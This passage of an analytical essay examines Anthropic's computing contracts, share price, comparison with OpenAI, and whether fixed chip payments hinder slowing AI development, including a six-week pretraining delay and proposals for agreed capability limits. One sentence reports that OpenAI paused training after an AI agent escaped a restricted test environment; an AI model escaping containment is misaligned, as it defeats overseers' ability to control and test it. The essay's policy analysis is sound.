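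Lenders' views are more useful here than shareholders', because a lender gains nothing extra if the company does very well. Lenders have also been more cautious. Blackstone receives more than 10% on its loan, and Kroll rated Anthropic just below investment grade. Both judgments came before Anthropic received the IPO money, which made default less likely.

The share price is also set by trading in a small part of the company. Sirois (2026), in *If Anthropic Does This It Could Reach $130 By Year End*, points to the tiny "free float", the shares that people can trade. A report that Dina links to valued Anthropic at about $1.5 trillion at the offer price, so the shares in the public offering were about 6% of the company. With so few shares available, a modest number of buyers or sellers can move the price a long way. Within two weeks, the stock fell by a third from its opening price to its low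 and then rose by about half, with no announced change in the commitments.

The share price affects whether Anthropic can pay. At $110, selling another billion shares would raise about $110 billion, almost a year of average payments before 2031. At $40, the same sale would raise only $40 billion and dilute existing shareholders just as much. A high price makes the commitments safer while it lasts, but it would probably collapse just when Anthropic most needed to sell shares.

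### How OpenAI's burden compares

OpenAI has committed to spend slightly more on computing than Anthropic and has less revenue. The fairest comparison comes from AIStockWire, which counts both companies' signed computing contracts at full value and excludes data center leases.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Signed computing contracts, mid-November 2026 | $671.5 billion | $730.4 billion |
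| Latest annual revenue pace | $81 billion | About $50 billion |
| Contracts per dollar of annual revenue | $8.30 | $14.60 |
| Contracts known to be non-cancelable | $441.7 billion | None |
| Contracts with no published exit terms | Little or none | $688 billion |

The OpenAI total is close to the $750 billion that The Information reported in September, according to Parekh. OpenAI's revenue pace comes from EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026), which reported that the pace had not grown for two months and that quarterly performance was nearly 20% below the company's projections.

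Relative to revenue, OpenAI's computing contracts are about three quarters larger than Anthropic's. Adjusting for accounting differences could narrow the gap, since Anthropic counts the full price of sales through cloud companies as revenue. But even subtracting all of Anthropic's sales, marketing and partnership costs, about a fifth of revenue, would raise its contracts to only about $10 per dollar of remaining revenue.

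Anthropic looks more tightly bound to its contracts than OpenAI, partly because it has disclosed more. OpenAI may be able to leave more of its contracts, but outsiders can't tell, because its suppliers' published documents don't give exit terms for most of the money it has committed.

In July, OpenAI expected to spend about $856 billion on compute and infrastructure from 2026 to 2030, according to *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn* (Stan, 2026). In February it had told investors about $600 billion, although that figure may have covered fewer kinds of spending. The July figure isn't comparable with Anthropic's $452 billion, because it is a forecast that includes purchases OpenAI has not yet contracted for, while Anthropic's figure covers only signed commitments and begins nine months later.

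The same presentation projected that OpenAI's revenue would rise from about $36 billion in 2026 to $350 billion in 2030, an average of 77% a year. Even with that growth, OpenAI expected to spend $278 billion more than it brought in. If planned revenue grows at that steady rate, but actual revenue is 20% lower every year and costs stay the same, OpenAI would need roughly another $150 billion. Anthropic would need only about half that growth rate to cover its signed contracts, but would need a higher rate if it kept adding contracts as fast as it did in 2026.

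OpenAI is also finding it harder to raise money. MarketWatch, citing the Financial Times, reported that OpenAI had reduced its latest funding target from $30 billion to $20 billion, partly because Anthropic had listed at a lower valuation than investors expected. If OpenAI had to cut back, some of its customers might move to Claude. But its unwanted chips would come onto the market, and Anthropic would still be paying the prices it agreed to when chips were scarce.

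## Whether fixed payments make it harder to slow AI development

Anthropic has enough cash to survive several years of weak sales. It may someday have to accept weaker sales by holding back a model it considers unsafe. Most of its computing contracts are take-or-pay, so it would still have to pay for most of its chips during the delay.

On 4 June 2026, three days after submitting its draft prospectus, Anthropic published a report recommending that the world keep "the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development", meaning work on the most capable models. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, an essay comparing the two documents, argues that the filing assumes development will never stop. The essay doesn't accuse Anthropic of hypocrisy, because the company had suffered real consequences that spring for one of its safety positions.

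### What a six-month delay would cost

Anthropic must pay about $70.7 billion in the year from October 2026 whether it releases its next model in March or September, so this obligation is not in itself a reason to hurry. But Anthropic mostly can't cut its bill by stopping training, as a company that rents chips by the hour could. Its bills also rise every year until about 2030, so it needs growing sales, which depend heavily on new models.

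The following example estimates the cost of releasing a model six months late. It assumes that:

- revenue is $20 billion a quarter, close to Anthropic's latest pace, and would grow 40% a year if the model came out on time
- each dollar of lost revenue saves 20 cents in selling costs and payments to cloud partners
- computing contracts cost $35 billion for the six months, with $6 billion of that serving customers and $29 billion going to research
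- a company that paid only for what it used would halve its research computing during the delay, and would also save 15 cents of serving costs per dollar of lost revenue

The table counts the six months of delay and the year after it.

| What happens to revenue | Revenue lost | Cost of delay with fixed payments | Cost of delay if the company pays only for use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays flat, then catches up at once when the model comes out | $5 billion | $4 billion | None (saves $11 billion) |
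| Stays flat, then grows 40% a year from the lower level | $24 billion | $19 billion | $1 billion |
| Falls 10% a quarter as customers leave, then grows 40% a year | $48 billion | $39 billion | $17 billion |

In the middle case, a delay costs $19 billion with fixed payments and almost nothing without them. The last column is too optimistic, though, because the company would do some of the cancelled research later, and because in late 2026 short-term computing cost at least twice as much as computing under most long contracts.

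Anthropic could afford any of these delays. Even $39 billion is about 16% of the roughly $248 billion it had after its listing. If revenue halved immediately, the cash would run out in late 2029 or early 2030, depending on how far the company could cut its other costs. So the contracts are unlikely to force Anthropic to release a dangerous model in 2027 to survive. Until late in the decade, the pressure to release would come mainly from lost profit and perhaps a lower share price.

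### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation. According to the cover of its prospectus, this means its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company affects, and the company's stated purpose of developing advanced AI responsibly "for the long-term benefit of humanity".

This allows the directors to delay a model but doesn't require them to. Delaware law protects directors who make an informed and disinterested decision about the balance, unless no sensible person would approve of it. Only shareholders with a large enough stake can enforce the duty in court, so a member of the public who thinks Anthropic is moving too fast can't sue.

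Ordinary shareholders would also struggle to vote out directors who delayed a model. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake, elects a majority of the board, and the seven founders hold 50.1% of the votes on most other matters. These arrangements protect the company from impatient shareholders, but they don't reduce what it owes Amazon or Broadcom.

Anthropic has mostly supported slowing down together with its rivals. In June it suggested that a slowdown might benefit the world, provided that competitors worldwide agreed and someone could enforce it, according to Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026). As Mowshowitz reads the October filing, the only part of the plan for "pacing" AI that Anthropic would carry out on its own was admitting embedded evaluators, who are outside researchers working inside the company.

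The amendment of 2 November made the question more urgent. In it, Anthropic added that, based on internal estimates and its expectations for future models, it "may imminently meet" its definition of "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI". The definition comes from its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the precautions it will take as its models become more capable. Rijo explains that Anthropic's models may therefore soon speed up its research enough to trigger extra safety rules.

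Three days later, METR, an outside nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, published evidence of such a speed-up. After reviewing Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff, METR estimated that the company was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely with the help of AI, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so readers can't check much of the reasoning.

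### Does the filing play down the danger?

Mowshowitz thinks the filing plays down both the danger of AI and Anthropic's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. He writes that Anthropic wanted to claim a grand mission while sounding as much like a normal company as possible. It mentioned the risk of human extinction only briefly and treated alignment, the problem of making AI systems act as people intend, mostly as routine.

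Anthropic warned investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, was much blunter a few weeks before the filing, writing that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". The State of AI reports that he put the chance above 10% within the decade and said the company did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. The filing's warning is a mild summary of that view, so Mowshowitz is probably right about the danger.

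It is harder to judge whether Anthropic also understated its willingness to give up revenue for safety. If it had expected to give up a lot, the threat of lawsuits would have given it a strong reason to tell investors. The muted language could mean that Anthropic expected only small sacrifices, or that its lawyers thought the description of its public benefit duty was enough warning.

In *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, Chakravorti (2026), a dean at Tufts University's Fletcher School, criticizes the filing for covering job losses, rogue AI agents and catastrophes only as risks to Anthropic. The filing mentions people's overreliance on AI once and never mentions the loss of human skills. Chakravorti wants Anthropic to publish a separate "Public Risk Statement" about the risks to everyone else.

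Chakravorti accepts that a prospectus is meant to tell investors about the risks they face, so he asks for a second document instead of a longer prospectus. His complaint is therefore better evidence of a gap in disclosure rules than of what Anthropic would do if safety and profit conflicted.

### The six-week delay

On 30 November, eleven days after its shares began trading, Anthropic announced that it had postponed pretraining of its next model from November to January. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns by predicting text. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) called pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" but argued that companies must slow down enough to develop AI safely.

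Amodei said no security incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic would extend it if safety work had not progressed enough by January. Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that the company was also moving more than 100 technical employees from teams that improve its models to work such as alignment.

Releasing the model six weeks late would cost about $5 billion if revenue follows the middle case above. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% that day, though other news may have lifted them.

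The delay shows that fixed payments don't stop Anthropic from slowing down briefly on its own. But it was an easy test, because the company had just raised more than $100 billion and most of its contracted chips had not yet arrived. A six-month delay in 2029, with payments of well over $100 billion a year, would be much harder to accept.

Amodei also announced that Anthropic would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones. He had previously called for 60 days, according to *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026). The difference may reflect how long Anthropic thinks it can wait while its rivals don't.

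### What the chips would do during a delay

During a delay, Anthropic can use its chips for safety research or to serve customers with existing models. Because the chip payments are fixed, running a safety experiment adds little cost beyond electricity and staff time. Electricity is about 5% of the yearly cost in the earlier estimate for Anthropic Direct.

The company could use only a small part of the spare capacity to serve customers. If each dollar of revenue requires 15 cents of computing, the $29 billion of research computing in the example could support almost $200 billion of extra sales, about five times what the company would sell in those six months. Most of the chips would therefore stay in research, where they could also make models more capable.

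One commenter on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, asked whether Anthropic had simply finished pretraining some models and would now spend the computing on later stages of their training. Another replied that someone inside the company would probably expose a fake pause after such a public promise.

Better measurements would help show whether fixed payments make a slowdown harder. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes figures on how the company allocates its compute. Anthropic expects this allocation to change if AI companies agree to slow down, and it plans to have embedded evaluators monitor such figures. If the share of compute going to safety research rose during a slowdown, that would be good evidence that the slowdown was real.

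### Would a slower Anthropic have less influence?

Anthropic has long argued that if powerful AI is coming anyway, it is better to have "safety-focused labs at the frontier" (quoted in Lansing 2026, *Anthropic Wants To Set The Rules*). On this view, a company that falls behind loses influence over how rivals and governments handle the risks.

Roger Dearnaley, a commenter on the LessWrong post, illustrated the argument with hypothetical numbers. If AI development has an 80% chance of going well when Anthropic does it quickly, but only 60% when another company does, then Anthropic would lower the chance of a good outcome by stopping alone. This conclusion depends on both numbers and on the assumption that Anthropic's presence doesn't make other companies go faster. If stopping gave the industry enough extra time to raise the 60% above 80%, it would be the better choice.

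The argument is also much weaker against a delay than against stopping for good. Amodei himself writes that a company that isn't leading can still pull others towards safer practices, though less strongly, and that being ahead speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, takes this as a reason for Anthropic not to race for first place.

How much influence Anthropic would lose by delaying depends partly on how far ahead it is. In *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, CA23 (2026) accepts that commercial success is very useful for influencing policy but doubts that Anthropic will ever have more than a month's lead to use for safety. If that is right, a six-month delay would put Anthropic at least five months behind unless its rivals waited too.

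### Two proposals for slowing down together

On the day Amodei announced the delay, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and president, Greg Brockman, called for AI companies to agree on limits. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, they proposed limiting how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Companies could raise the limits as safety methods improved, but would have to show they had enough safeguards before passing each one. OpenAI had paused training of its most capable models in September, after an AI agent escaped from a restricted test environment.

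According to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026), Altman and Brockman did not specify the first limit, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. They did suggest a measure, perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text after pretraining; lower scores are better. A perplexity of 2 means the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing between two equally likely words or word fragments.

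Researchers usually report the logarithm of perplexity, called the loss. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) gives OpenAI's loss as about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, an early model behind ChatGPT, and about 0.76 when its models began solving open mathematical problems. If these are natural logarithms, perplexity fell from about 2.7 to about 2.1.

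Anthropic's chief science officer replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan published Anthropic's loss figures and offered to work on shared measures, but warned that loss has drawbacks as the basis for a limit. Each company measures it on its own private code, so the figures aren't comparable. Loss also doesn't capture anything a model gains from reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards good answers. Two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o1, have almost the same loss, but they score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's capability index.

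Kaplan argued that a limit on pretraining alone would push companies to do more reinforcement learning, which might be more dangerous. Fixed payments make this shift more likely, because a company that has already paid for its chips has a strong reason to use them for whatever the limit still allows. An effective agreement would therefore have to cover reinforcement learning too.

### What an agreed limit would do to signed contracts

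An agreement between AI companies to slow development would probably not release Anthropic from its contracts with suppliers, because it can leave its three big cloud contracts only after a serious breach by the supplier. Even a law against training models above some limit might not release it. Courts sometimes excuse companies from contracts that a new law makes impossible to perform, but Anthropic could still legally pay for the chips and use them to serve customers.

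Anthropic's clearest way to cut spending is to end its SpaceX contracts, which it will soon be able to do at short notice. But if Anthropic slowed down alone, SpaceX could use the same chips to train Grok. Giving up the chips would be less likely to help a rival overtake Anthropic if a joint limit also covered SpaceX.

A joint limit would also make a delay less costly, because customers would have less reason to leave. In the earlier table, this reduces the loss from $39 billion to $19 billion. Each model could also sell for longer before a better one replaced it, which would give the company more time to recover its research costs.

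But contracts signed in advance remove much of the financial reward for agreeing to slow down. In the earlier example of two competing companies, each made $50 billion more if both halved their spending on compute. If both had already signed take-or-pay contracts for the higher amount, agreeing to use less would save them nothing until the contracts ended.

Suppliers and lenders would also have reasons to oppose a strict limit. If demand for chips fell, Broadcom could lose sales, and the chips that secure its customers' loans would be worth less. Anthropic could reduce this conflict in future contracts by asking for the right to postpone deliveries if a law or an industry agreement limited training. Suppliers would presumably charge more for that right, as they do for short contracts.
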